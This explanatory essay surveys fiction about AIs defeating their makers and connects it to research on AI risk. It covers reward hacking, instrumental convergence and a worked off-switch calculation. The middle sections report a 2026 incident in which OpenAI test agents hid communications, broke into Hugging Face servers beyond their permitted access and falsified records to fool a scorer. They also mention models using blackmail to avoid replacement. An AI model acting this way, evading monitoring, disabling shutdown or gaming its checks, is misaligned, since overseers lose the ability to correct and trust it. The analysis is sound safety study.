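# Stories in which a human-built AI wins a war against its makers, and what they show about fears of losing control

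## What are these stories, and which are the main ones?

Stories in which a human-built artificial intelligence wins a war against its makers are a small part of science fiction about machine revolt. Reference works usually list them under "robot uprising" or "cybernetic revolt", which also cover many more stories in which the people win. The first famous example was a Czech play staged in 1921. The plot has since appeared in an American magazine story, a Hollywood film and its animated prequel, a tabletop game, and a novel narrated by one of the winning robots.

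The fear behind these stories appears in earlier novels. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein refuses to build a mate for his creature because he fears that their descendants might endanger the human species. Samuel Butler spent three chapters of *Erewhon* (1872) on an argument that machines could one day outgrow people, and the citizens of his imaginary country respond by banning machinery. In both books, people act before the new race exists, so no war takes place.

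Three conditions define the pattern: people built the machine, a devastating war takes place between it and them, and the machine wins. "Machine" here covers anything that humans designed and manufactured, so the victor can be made of artificial flesh, like the robots of the 1921 play, or be a whole population of robots. A war is devastating if it kills a large share of humanity or brings down its governments, which rules out *Westworld* (1973), where robots kill the guests of an amusement park. The machine wins if it decides what happens to the surviving humans and they have no organised force left that could reverse the result. It still counts as the winner if a few rebels hold out in tunnels or forests, or if it does not prosper afterwards.

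### The main works

Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), the English version of a Czech play he published in Prague in 1920, is about an island factory that makes artificial workers from synthetic living matter and sells them by the thousand. Governments arm the robots as soldiers, a robot organisation at Havre issues a manifesto to all other robots, and a revolt spreads round the world. The robots storm the factory and kill everyone in it except Alquist, the company's builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. A year later he is the last human alive, and the robots are dying out too, because even the best wear out after about twenty years and nobody left knows the formula for making more.

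At the end of the play, Alquist, whom the robots have assigned to rediscover the formula, meets two of them, Primus and Helena, who have fallen in love and are each willing to die for the other. He lets them go, calling them Adam and Eve. How much weight a reader gives this ending depends partly on the edition. Nigel Playfair, who adapted Paul Selver's translation for the English stage, cut about sixty lines, including most of Alquist's closing speech. He also removed a robot named Damon and gave his lines to another, Radius, so Radius proclaims the rule of the robots in the 1923 text, while Seton Hill University's guide to the play, *RUR*, names Damon as the leader. According to the same guide, the factory manager's wife, also called Helena, burned the formula, hoping that ending production would halt the world's economic and political collapse.

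Much of the killing in Čapek's play comes before the revolt. In the second act a servant reads aloud from old newspapers that robot soldiers in a Balkan war have killed more than 700,000 citizens of the territory they occupy, evidently on their commander's orders. In Madrid robot infantry has fired on a crowd, leaving nine thousand dead and wounded. Čapek credited his brother Josef with coining the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. The word entered English through this play.

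Harlan Ellison published "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" in the magazine *IF* in March 1967. In the story, the United States, the Soviet Union and China are fighting a third world war so complex that each builds an underground supercomputer, called AM for Allied Mastercomputer, to direct its weapons and troops. AM becomes conscious, turns the war on all of humanity, and keeps five people alive to torture them forever. After 109 years, the narrator, Ted, and another prisoner, Ellen, find a way to kill the other three. Ted then kills Ellen, and AM punishes him by turning him into a soft, slow creature with no mouth.

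Summaries of the story differ on how three computers became one. According to LitCharts' study guide to *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, the machines linked themselves into a single entity. In other retellings, the American computer wakes first and absorbs its rivals. In both versions, three states that were each arming against the other two end up with a common opponent.

In *The Matrix* (1999), by the Wachowskis, the computer hacker Neo finds out that the city he lives in is a simulation. The real date is some two centuries later, and machines have won a war against humanity. They keep people in pods as a source of power and feed the simulated world into their brains. A minority has escaped to an underground city, Zion, and is still fighting. Neo's teacher Morpheus doesn't know who struck first, but he says that people darkened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power.

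*The Second Renaissance*, a two-part animated film in the anthology *The Animatrix* (2003), tells the history leading up to *The Matrix*. People build humanoid robots as servants, and in 2090 one of them, B1-66ER, kills an owner who plans to have it destroyed. After governments start to destroy robots by the million, the survivors set up their own country in the desert, Zero One, whose factories soon outcompete everyone else's. The human nations reject its request to join the United Nations, blockade it and then attack it with nuclear weapons, but they lose the war that follows. At the surrender ceremony in New York, the machines' representative signs the document and then sets off a nuclear bomb.

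*Reign of Steel* (1997), by David Pulver, is a background book for GURPS, a role-playing game from the American publisher Steve Jackson Games. It gives a detailed chronology of humanity's defeat. On 15 March 2031 a supercomputer at a biotechnology firm in Manila becomes self-aware, names itself Overmind and concludes that humanity will destroy itself within 25 to 50 years, which would endanger Overmind too. It awakens a dozen other computers, and together they release engineered diseases while offering their owners cures for some of the milder ones. About two thirds of humanity is dead by the winter of 2033. Open war begins the next spring and lasts until about 2037, when some 40 million people remain.

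Players enter this world in 2047, ten years after the defeat. Eighteen AIs, called Zoneminds, have divided the earth and the moon among themselves, and they disagree about what to do with the 31 million people still living. Several use them as slaves, others hunt them, and the one in Brisbane experiments on them. The one in London mostly leaves them alone if they stay away from its installations. People in the eastern United States believe a tame computer is helping them hold out against the machines, but that computer is their Zonemind.

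C. Robert Cargill's novel *Sea of Rust* (2017) starts later still, fifteen years after the death of the last human. The narrator, Brittle, is a robot that was built to care for people and now scavenges spare parts from failing machines in the wasteland of the American Midwest. In flashbacks, Brittle recounts how people attacked a settlement of free robots, some robots took revenge, and the government's order to shut every robot down led to a war of extermination. Victory has not brought the robots freedom, because giant mainframe intelligences hunt down the independent ones to absorb their minds.

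### Cases just outside the pattern

Skynet, the military computer network in James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), does not win its war, though many readers will think of it first. It meets two of the conditions: an American company built it for the armed forces, and it starts a nuclear war that kills most of humanity. But by 2029 human fighters led by John Connor have broken its defences. Because it is losing, Skynet sends a killer robot back to 1984 to murder Connor's mother before he is born, and the film follows that mission.

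In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a computer defeats its makers without a war. The United States gives the computer, Colossus, control of its nuclear missiles and the task of preventing war. Colossus joins forces with its Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands obedience from both governments. When its makers secretly try to regain control, it kills enough people to show that its threats are real, and they submit. Colossus uses nuclear weapons as punishment and warning, and no army ever fights it.

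Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", published in June 1950, has even less violence. By 2052, four computers called the Machines run the economies of the world's four regions. They begin to make small errors that harm people connected with a movement opposed to them. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, works out that the Machines are making these errors deliberately to quietly move their opponents out of positions of influence, because they judge that humanity needs their guidance. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is a grimmer story of the same kind. Its robots have orders to serve people and guard them from harm, and they take this so literally that they forbid any activity with a risk of injury and use medicine to make objectors happy.

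Unlike Asimov's stories, Fred Saberhagen's berserker series, which he began in 1963, is full of violence. The berserkers are vast automated warships with a single standing instruction, to destroy life. An alien species built them to defeat another, and they wiped out both before they reached human space. They did defeat their makers, but those makers were not human. In the 1978 television series *Battlestar Galactica*, an extinct reptilian race made the robot Cylons, but in the 2003 remake people made them as servants. The Cylons in the remake come close to defeating their makers. Their surprise attack nearly exterminates humanity, but a fleet of survivors escapes and some of the Cylons later join it.

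The table sets the five main works beside the four nearest cases.

| Work | Who built the machine, and why | How the war starts | How it ends | What becomes of the survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Čapek, *R.U.R.* (1920) | A private company, to sell cheap labour | Robots revolt worldwide after governments have armed them | The robots kill everyone but one man | Alquist has to search for the lost formula |
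| Ellison, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | Three superpowers, to direct their forces in a world war | People start it; AM turns it on all of them | AM kills all but five | AM tortures them; in the end only Ted is left |
| The Wachowskis, *The Matrix* (1999), with *The Second Renaissance* (2003) | Human society, to have servants and workers | Human nations bomb the machines' country | Human leaders surrender and die | Most live in pods inside a simulation; some hold out in Zion |
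| Pulver, *Reign of Steel* (1997) | Human firms, to do research and other work | Computers spread plagues, then attack openly in 2034 | Only guerrilla bands still resist by about 2037 | 31 million in 2047: slaves, prey, test subjects or tolerated neighbours |
| Cargill, *Sea of Rust* (2017) | Human industry, to have servants and workers | The government orders every robot shut down after violence on both sides | The robots exterminate humanity | There are none |
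| Cameron, *The Terminator* (1984) | A company working for the US military, to run its defences | Skynet starts a nuclear war | Human fighters win by 2029 | They are free, in ruins |
| Jones, *Colossus* (1966; film 1970) | The US government, to prevent war | There is no war, only threats and reprisals | The governments submit | They live under Colossus's rule |
| Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | Human society, to manage the economy | There is no war | The Machines stay in charge | They live in peace, and few know who is steering |
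| Saberhagen, the berserker stories (from 1963) | An alien species, to defeat another | The two species are already at war | The berserkers destroy both | None of the makers remain; humans fight the berserkers later |

### Four terms from research on AI risk

Words such as "revolt" and "uprising" cover several things that researchers distinguish. One is loss of control, which means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system whose actions affect them, whatever its motives. In Čapek's second act, people still have control they could use. Radius smashes the statues in the drawing room, refuses to work and tells Helena that he wants to be master over people. Under a strict factory rule, robots that suffer such attacks go to the stamping mill, but Helena asks for an exception and Radius walks out of the room. By the end of the third act he is giving the orders, and nobody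 is left who could send him to the mill.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. Radius was misaligned while his makers could still have destroyed him, so misalignment can exist without loss of control. It can also exist without hatred, since AM hates people and Colossus does not, but both do things their builders never wanted. Colossus is a less clear example because it carries out the task it was given. It ends war, as its makers asked, but it also becomes their ruler, which they had not asked for.

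An AI takeover has happened when AI systems have gained decisive power over humanity against its will, by force or otherwise. This includes Colossus, which rules by threat, as well as the armies of Zero One. Skynet escapes human control and kills billions of people but fails to take over. Asimov's Machines are harder to classify because they hold decisive power and have deliberately weakened the people who object, yet most of humanity doesn't know there is anything to object to. Whether they rule against humanity's will depends on whether people can oppose something they don't know about.

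Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of civilisation, with human extinction as the extreme case. Among the main works, humans are extinct in *Sea of Rust* and only one elderly builder survives in *R.U.R.*, while the machines of *The Matrix* destroy civilisation but keep humans alive for their own use. Takeover and catastrophe can each occur without the other. Asimov's Machines take charge and people live well under them, whereas in Ellison's story humans had already caused a catastrophe, a world war, before AM became conscious. Because risk is a matter of probability, a researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a hundred can call the risk serious and still expect it not to happen.

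## How do the makers lose control?

The makers in these stories lose control in four main ways. They give the machine authority because it works faster or better than people, it follows an order too literally, it comes to hate them, or it fights back when they try to switch it off. Many stories combine several. Researchers who worry about AI put more weight on how developers set a system's goals and train it. In July 2026, a break-in by AI agents at OpenAI added some real evidence to the stories and arguments.

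### What goes wrong in the stories

In James Cameron's *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), people give away authority one step at a time, as a reprogrammed killer robot explains to Sarah Connor. A computer company supplies chips that let stealth bombers fly without crews, and the bombers do so well that Congress funds Skynet. Skynet takes over the country's strategic defence on 4 August 1997, and people no longer have any part in defence decisions. AM was similarly built by powers that could no longer manage their war themselves. Nobody in either story means to give up control for good, but they want an advantage over an enemy, and having a human approve each decision slows them down.

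In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", the inventor Sledge loses control of his robots, the humanoids, because of the order he gives them. He builds them after a weapon based on his own discovery has devastated his planet, and he orders them to obey people and guard them from harm. In practice, the humanoids put guarding people ahead of obeying them. When Sledge tries and fails to destroy the distant machine that directs them, they operate on his brain. He wakes up cheerful, convinced that he only imagined inventing them. The operation is a success by the terms of his order, because his misery was a harm and the humanoids have removed it.

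Colossus follows its instructions just as faithfully. Near the end of the film, it truthfully tells the world that people built it to prevent war and that it has done so.

AM, by contrast, acts out of hatred. Ted thinks it takes revenge on the last people within reach because its makers gave it a mind but left it stuck underground with nothing to do except think. In *R.U.R.*, the robots' hatred comes from an attempt to prevent it. Helena persuades Dr Gall, who runs the factory's physiological research, to make some robots more like people, because she believes that robots couldn't hate people if they understood them. Her husband replies that nobody hates people as much as people do. Gall gives one robot, Radius, an unusually large brain, and Radius becomes a leader of the revolt. The machines of Zero One have something closer to a political grievance after the mass destruction and the blockade.

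*Terminator 2* also has the best-known scene of an AI defending itself. Skynet becomes self-aware on 29 August, twenty-five days after it goes online, and its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet then fires missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian counterstrike will kill its enemies in the United States. HAL, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), turns on its crew after two of them discuss disconnecting it. In both films the attempt to regain control sets off the killing, so the humans would have been safer acting much earlier or doing nothing.

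### What researchers think could go wrong

Sledge gives the humanoids their goal in one sentence, but developers of modern AI systems mostly can't set a goal that way. They train a system by letting it try things, scoring the results, and adjusting it to do more of what scored well. The scoring rule approximates what the developers want, and the approximation can be poor.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives an example that is about a decade old. A program was learning to play a boat-racing game that rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to hit the same few targets again and again, and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend. As in Williamson's story, the machine does exactly what the rule rewards.

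A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good scoring rule. This is called goal misgeneralisation. Suppose developers train a program to fetch a coin from a maze, and the coin is in the far corner of every training maze. A program that has learned to go to the far corner earns the same score as one that has learned to look for coins, so the developers can't tell which they have until somebody puts the coin elsewhere. None of the four fictional causes closely matches this, perhaps because a system that looks fine until circumstances change makes a dull scene.

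Mistakes of this sort would be much less dangerous if people could always switch the system off and try again. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in 2008 that they might not be able to, because very different goals give a capable agent the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named this thesis instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to keep people away from the switch.

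A small calculation shows why an AI could disable its off switch without fearing or hating people. Suppose an agent's task is worth 100 if it finishes and nothing if it doesn't, and there is a 40% chance that people will shut it down first. Disabling the switch guarantees that the agent finishes, but carries a penalty of 5. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.6 × 100 = 60. If it disables the switch, it gets 100 − 5 = 95. An agent that picks the larger number therefore disables the switch. It would do the same at any penalty below 40, or at a penalty of 5 if the chance of a shutdown were only 6%.

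The example assumes a good deal. The agent knows about the switch and is able to disable it. Disabling it always works and brings no other consequences. The agent compares expected values and acts on the result, and it gives no weight to people's wish to stop it. Changing one assumption at a time can reverse the answer:

| Situation | Leave the switch alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 60 | 95 |
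| Disabling works only half the time, and failure ends the task | 60 | 45 |
| Disabling costs 50 instead of 5 | 60 | 50 |
| The agent's goal is people's good, and they would press the switch only if the finished task would harm them by 50 | 60 | 35 |

Monitoring and secure design belong in the second and third rows, since they make tampering less likely to succeed or make it take more effort. They stop working if the agent becomes good enough at evading them. The last row is a simple version of Russell's remedy, which is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would treat a person reaching for the switch as evidence that its task has probably turned out to be a bad idea. In that row, disabling the switch gives 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 − 5 = 35, because the agent would finish the task even when it is harmful. The remedy depends on the machine believing that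 people press the switch for good reasons. The humanoids would not believe this, because they think they know better than Sledge what is good for him.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were language models that worked through tasks by running commands on a computer. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Each agent had to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof of success. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, each on an isolated virtual computer, and had switched off many of the safeguards it applies to its public products.

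Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and the agents rarely gave up. They discovered that they could use a shared store of software packages to leave each other messages and reach the internet. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that had been left exposed online. Over the next two days, agents used these and previously unknown security flaws to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and copy some private data. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on this message board during the incident were among those 198.

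Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading the agents' messages and records of their reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They divided up the work and set deadlines, and some gave orders to others.

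The investigation also changed the explanation of what the agents were after. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task within hours of starting the message board, whereas Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. They held the flag back because they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained it. Most of what they did next was an attempt to find out how the scorer worked and deceive it, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the break-in could not have improved any score.

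This account of the motives rests partly on AI tools, which sorted the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour. An agent could have more than one reason. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in acquiring credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 in helping other agents. The investigators had no time to check the sorting carefully, and they warn that it was often hard to distinguish wanting solutions from wanting information about the scorer. OpenAI also set the dates they could investigate, and the two sides agreed on a fixed list of questions beforehand. But the investigators could read the agents' own reasoning, which is far better evidence of motives than behaviour alone.

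All three causes that researchers name, or something close to them, appear in the incident. The cheating was reward hacking on a large scale. OpenAI found that agents had probed forbidden parts of their surroundings more and more often during one of the model's training runs, and that the training had then reinforced this behaviour. It also believes that the unauthorised messaging began as a spillover from training agents to work together, which is a case of a system applying a lesson where it doesn't belong. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access because these might be generally useful, as instrumental convergence predicts.

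The agents also differed from Williamson's humanoids in that they had not misunderstood what their makers wanted. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged that Hugging Face lay outside the task, and sometimes that attacking it was wrong. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did.

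The agents did not revolt, either. They asked people for nothing and showed little interest in them, whereas the robots of *R.U.R.* issue a manifesto and Colossus makes demands of governments. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously. Agents did learn to falsify parts of their records, but they meant to deceive the scorer. In his summary of the joint findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

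Some of the agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. One agent told another to go ahead only if it would "accept permadeath". A machine that put its own survival first, as Skynet does, would have refused. The worked example doesn't fully predict this behaviour either, because it describes an agent that cares about finishing its own task. Several of the volunteers had concluded that their own task was already lost, but others gave up a real chance of success to help the group.

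OpenAI could have stopped the test at any time, but for more than a week it did not know that there was anything to stop. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They hold that it requires a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Skynet's operators notice the danger and decide correctly, but they can't carry out the decision. At OpenAI, the sensing failed. Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, Hugging Face lost control of some of its own servers for two days, and the agents gained nothing lasting from it.

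Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks talk of rogue machines misses the point. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames the company for neglecting basic engineering practices that would have prevented the incident. She thinks OpenAI benefits from describing its models as having intentions, because this excuses the company and makes its products look powerful. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) summarizes Perrow's theory that small failures in a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another can combine into a disaster, even when each part seems to work as intended.

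OpenAI's own figures support Khlaaf's point about the engineering. The company found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for the public version of ChatGPT. Before the incident, it monitored its models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in this test. It says the improved monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But poor engineering only explains why nothing stopped the agents. OpenAI still has reason to investigate why hundreds of them tried.

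### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

Some newspapers compared the agents with Skynet. Many scientists think that stories like *The Terminator* confuse intelligence with a wish for power, an objection that is older than the incident. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who then led AI science at Facebook, made this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and say that intelligence does not supply the goal.

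Some argue that people connect intelligence with dominance because humans descend from primates whose intelligence helped them rise in their groups. Natural selection also gave every animal an instinct to survive. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they lack this instinct. Even among intelligent animals, the connection between intelligence and dominance is weak, since orangutans mostly live alone and female Asian elephants cooperate without a clear hierarchy.

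The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar case in a passage reprinted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016). He accuses the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. According to Belshaw's *AI, domination, and moral character*, LeCun later told the *Financial Times* that films had conditioned people to expect machines to compete with them. He said intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate, even in humans.

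This is a good argument against AM and the robots of *R.U.R.* It is much weaker against instrumental convergence, which starts from the same premise that intelligence and goals are separate. The agent in the worked example has no instincts. In an online debate that followed the article, Russell replied to LeCun that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will still disable a person who might switch it off, if that is the best way to get the coffee. LeCun answered that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once the coffee has arrived. He added that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, or without a way to add more later.

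The two men agree about the arithmetic but disagree about whether engineers can be relied on to prevent the problem. LeCun expects designers to notice it and fix it, as they do with other machines, while Russell doubts that they can list in advance everything a capable system must not do. The events of July 2026 somewhat favour Russell, because a leading company left safeguards off while testing a highly persistent model on a task that rewarded breaking into things. They also weaken the point about natural selection. Training is a selection process too, since it makes rewarded behaviour more common, and OpenAI says it made its agents more inclined to probe where they shouldn't. However, the agents that crashed their own runs support LeCun's view of survival instincts.

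Isaac Asimov is cited on both sides of this dispute. In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun praise his First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. They treat it as recognition that machines can serve whatever goals people set. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, is also a sceptic and thinks the debate about superhuman AI relies on flawed intuitions about intelligence. But she remembers Asimov's robots for misconstruing their laws. Her reading fits the stories better, since many of their plots depend on a law producing a result nobody wanted. Sledge's order includes a duty to guard people from harm, much like the First Law, and his customers lose their freedom because of it.

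Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are sceptical for another reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should control, like electricity or the internet, and reject the picture of it as a separate species that determines its own future. They don't expect AI systems to become much more capable than people who have AI to help them. They therefore think people can control AI with ordinary methods: audits before release, monitoring during use, automatic cut-outs, and limiting each system's access to what its job requires. They also expect companies to want these methods, because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be profitable.

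The Hugging Face incident partly supports this view. The methods on their list look right, since OpenAI says that monitoring would have caught the agents early and has responded with stricter isolation and access controls. Their confidence that companies will apply such methods looks less justified, at least for tests inside the laboratory, where an error loses the company no customers until it reaches someone else's servers. The essay also sets aside military AI because it involves secret capabilities and different pressures, so it leaves out the setting in which Skynet, AM and Colossus all begin.

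### Which causes carry over to real systems

Of the four fictional causes, handing over authority has the most straightforward real-world counterpart. In a piece published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if a person must approve every action a system takes, either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a competitor with a less safe system wins. Skynet's funders face the same pressure, but from an enemy instead of a competitor. People can lose control this way even if they act sensibly at every step and no machine schemes against them.

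The order carried out too literally has a real counterpart in reward hacking, except that a capable system may understand perfectly well what its makers want and still pursue a high score instead. Better understanding alone would not have saved Sledge, because he also needed machines that would act on what he meant and let him change his mind.

The argument that an AI would resist being switched off is correct if its assumptions hold, but the evidence from practice only partly supports it. In laboratory tests, some models have used blackmail to avoid being replaced, whereas the agents at OpenAI seemed to value access and information more than staying in operation. A system could resist shutdown in one setting and volunteer for it in another, depending on its goal.

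None of these arguments depends on the machine feeling hatred or anything else, and neither does the evidence from July. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) argues that the agents in that incident did not need to feel loyalty or fear death to behave in sophisticated ways. It also warns against saying that the agents "wanted" an answer key. The word does little harm if it only means that their actions were directed at a result, but it easily suggests a character with feelings, like AM.

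Loss of control doesn't require a sudden awakening either. *Terminator 2* puts Skynet's at 2.14 in the morning, and *Reign of Steel* gives a date for Overmind's. But consciousness makes no difference to the choice between 60 and 95, and nothing woke up at OpenAI in July. The company's timeline begins on 12 May, when an agent left a note asking others for a missing file. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission, and on 26 June agents obtained administrator rights over the software store. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security alert on 5 July did not realise that the agents were communicating with each other.

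## Why is there a war and not a settlement?

In *The Second Renaissance*, the machines try a court plea, emigration, trade and diplomacy before they fight. The film presents itself as a record from the machines' archive, so viewers get the winners' account, in which humans turn down every chance of peace.

The first chance for a settlement comes in 2090, at the trial of B1-66ER, a robot that killed its owner, his pets and a mechanic instructed to deactivate it. B1-66ER pleads self-defence and says it did not want to die. The prosecution argues that people have a right to destroy their property. B1-66ER loses the case, and the authorities destroy it. When robots and human sympathisers protest across America and Europe, the authorities use deadly force against both. Governments then set out to destroy every robot in the world.

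The survivors' move to the desert puts some distance between the two sides and might have ended the conflict, but Zero One makes better AI than anyone else, sells it worldwide, and draws away so much industry that stock markets crash. The UN Security Council is already discussing a blockade when Zero One's ambassadors apply for membership. The human nations reject the application and go ahead with the blockade. The machines survive the nuclear attack of 2148 because radiation doesn't harm them, and they declare war only after that attack.

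In the third act of Čapek's play, by contrast, the people want a deal but have nothing left to trade. The robots have surrounded the house. Busman, the general manager, proposes to buy safe passage with old Rossum's papers, which contain the secret of making robots. The people would live, and the robots could make more of themselves instead of dying out. But when Helena's husband, Domin, goes to fetch the papers, they are gone, because Helena burned them that morning. Even with the papers, the deal would have required trust. The robots could still kill the people after getting the papers, or the people could sail away with the secret if the robots let them go first.

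The loss of the papers is an accident of the plot. The refusal in *The Second Renaissance* is harder to explain because the governments have received an offer. They may be foolish or cruel, but political scientists have also worked out when rational governments would refuse an offer.

### Why enemies usually have a deal available

Wars destroy lives and wealth, and both sides know this beforehand. Whatever the result of a war, both would have been better off agreeing to it at the start without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this the central puzzle about war. He accepts that leaders are sometimes irrational, and that some benefit from wars that harm their soldiers and citizens, but he asks whether rational leaders who act in their country's interest could still end up fighting. Each side may want what the other has, and no world government exists to stop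 them from fighting, but neither fact explains why they don't settle on terms that reflect their strength.

Fearon finds two good explanations. The first is hidden information. Each side knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reason to misrepresent them to get better terms. The second is a commitment problem, where both sides prefer some deal to war but at least one would later have reason to break it. He is less convinced by a third explanation, that the sides are fighting over something that can't be divided, such as the throne of Spain, because the side that gets the throne can usually offer the other something else.

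Suppose people and an AI have 1 unit of resources to divide. If they fight, the winner takes all of it and each side loses 0.05 to the fighting. The AI has a 0.3 chance of winning, so war is worth 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 to the AI and 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65 to people. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.25 and 0.35 is therefore better for both than fighting. The AI's low chance of winning limits its share of a deal but doesn't cause a war.

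Hidden information can remove this range. Say the AI has secretly found a way into the army's communications and knows that its real chance of winning is 0.5. It will refuse anything below 0.45, while people, who still believe the chance is 0.3, will offer at most 0.35. The AI can't easily convince them, because a weaker AI would make the same claim, and if this one showed people how it got in, they would shut it out.

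To show the commitment problem, the example needs a second period, with another unit to divide. The AI's chance of winning is 0.3 now and will be 0.8 in the next period. A war now decides who gets both units, so it is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.05 = 1.35 to people. If they keep the peace, they can get at most all of the first unit and 0.25 of the second, because by then the AI could get 0.75 by fighting. That total of 1.25 is less than they expect from war, so they attack first.

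Yet both would prefer a deal in which the AI let people have the first unit and promised them 0.4 of the second. People would get 1.4 and the AI 0.6, compared with the 1.35 and 0.55 they can expect from a war now. But in the second period the AI could keep its promise and have 0.6, or break it, fight and expect 0.75. People can foresee this, so Fearon blames preventive war on the lack of any way to guarantee such promises rather than on the rival's growth itself.

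The size of the jump matters too. If the AI's chance were going to rise only to 0.6, peace would be worth up to 1.45 to people and they would have no reason to attack. Powell (2006) finds that several kinds of commitment problem share this mechanism, in which large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down.

This gives the governments in *The Second Renaissance* a motive besides spite. Zero One grows richer and more advanced every year, so the governments will never be in a better position to fight it. Admitting it to the United Nations would not slow its growth. But a preventive war only makes sense for a side that is likely to win. In the example, people should attack only if their present chance of winning is above 0.65. The governments in the film seem to have badly overestimated their chance.

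### Goldstein's case that AI and humanity could fight

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, thinks both of these problems would be worse between people and AI than between two states. His 2025 paper in *AI and Society*, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, is about AI systems that have roughly human abilities and whose goals conflict with people's. He assumes that both sides act rationally and asks whether they could still end up at war.

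Rival states have often fought before and know a good deal about each other's weapons. Nobody has ever fought a war against an AI, and its score on a multiple-choice test is little help in predicting who would win. Familiar weapons might also work differently against a machine. A biological weapon, for example, could have no effect. The humans who bomb Zero One misjudge their weapons in this way. Goldstein adds that many people may go on thinking of AI systems as docile tools. Leaders who think this way are certain they would win and see no reason to offer the AI anything.

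He expects shifts in power because AI systems improve, sometimes suddenly, as developers use more data and computing power, and because AI may increasingly do the work of improving AI. One of his historical parallels is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent a shift in power.

Some compromises would themselves cause such a shift. Agreeing to an off switch would weaken the AI's position in every later negotiation, and agreeing to do without one would weaken people's. The same goes for an AI's freedom to improve itself, where a partial concession produces a partial shift. So besides giving a machine a reason to resist, as in Russell's example of the coffee robot, an off switch is very hard to write a treaty about.

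Goldstein's third problem is how far a war goes once it has begun. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that enemies often limit a war without discussing it, by both stopping at an obvious line, such as a coast or the use of nuclear weapons. These limits work best when each side can answer a violation in kind. An AI may have no civilians or cities of its own, and its data centres may be inside human cities. People would then have nothing comparable to spare in return for the AI sparing their cities, and a limited war could easily become a total one.

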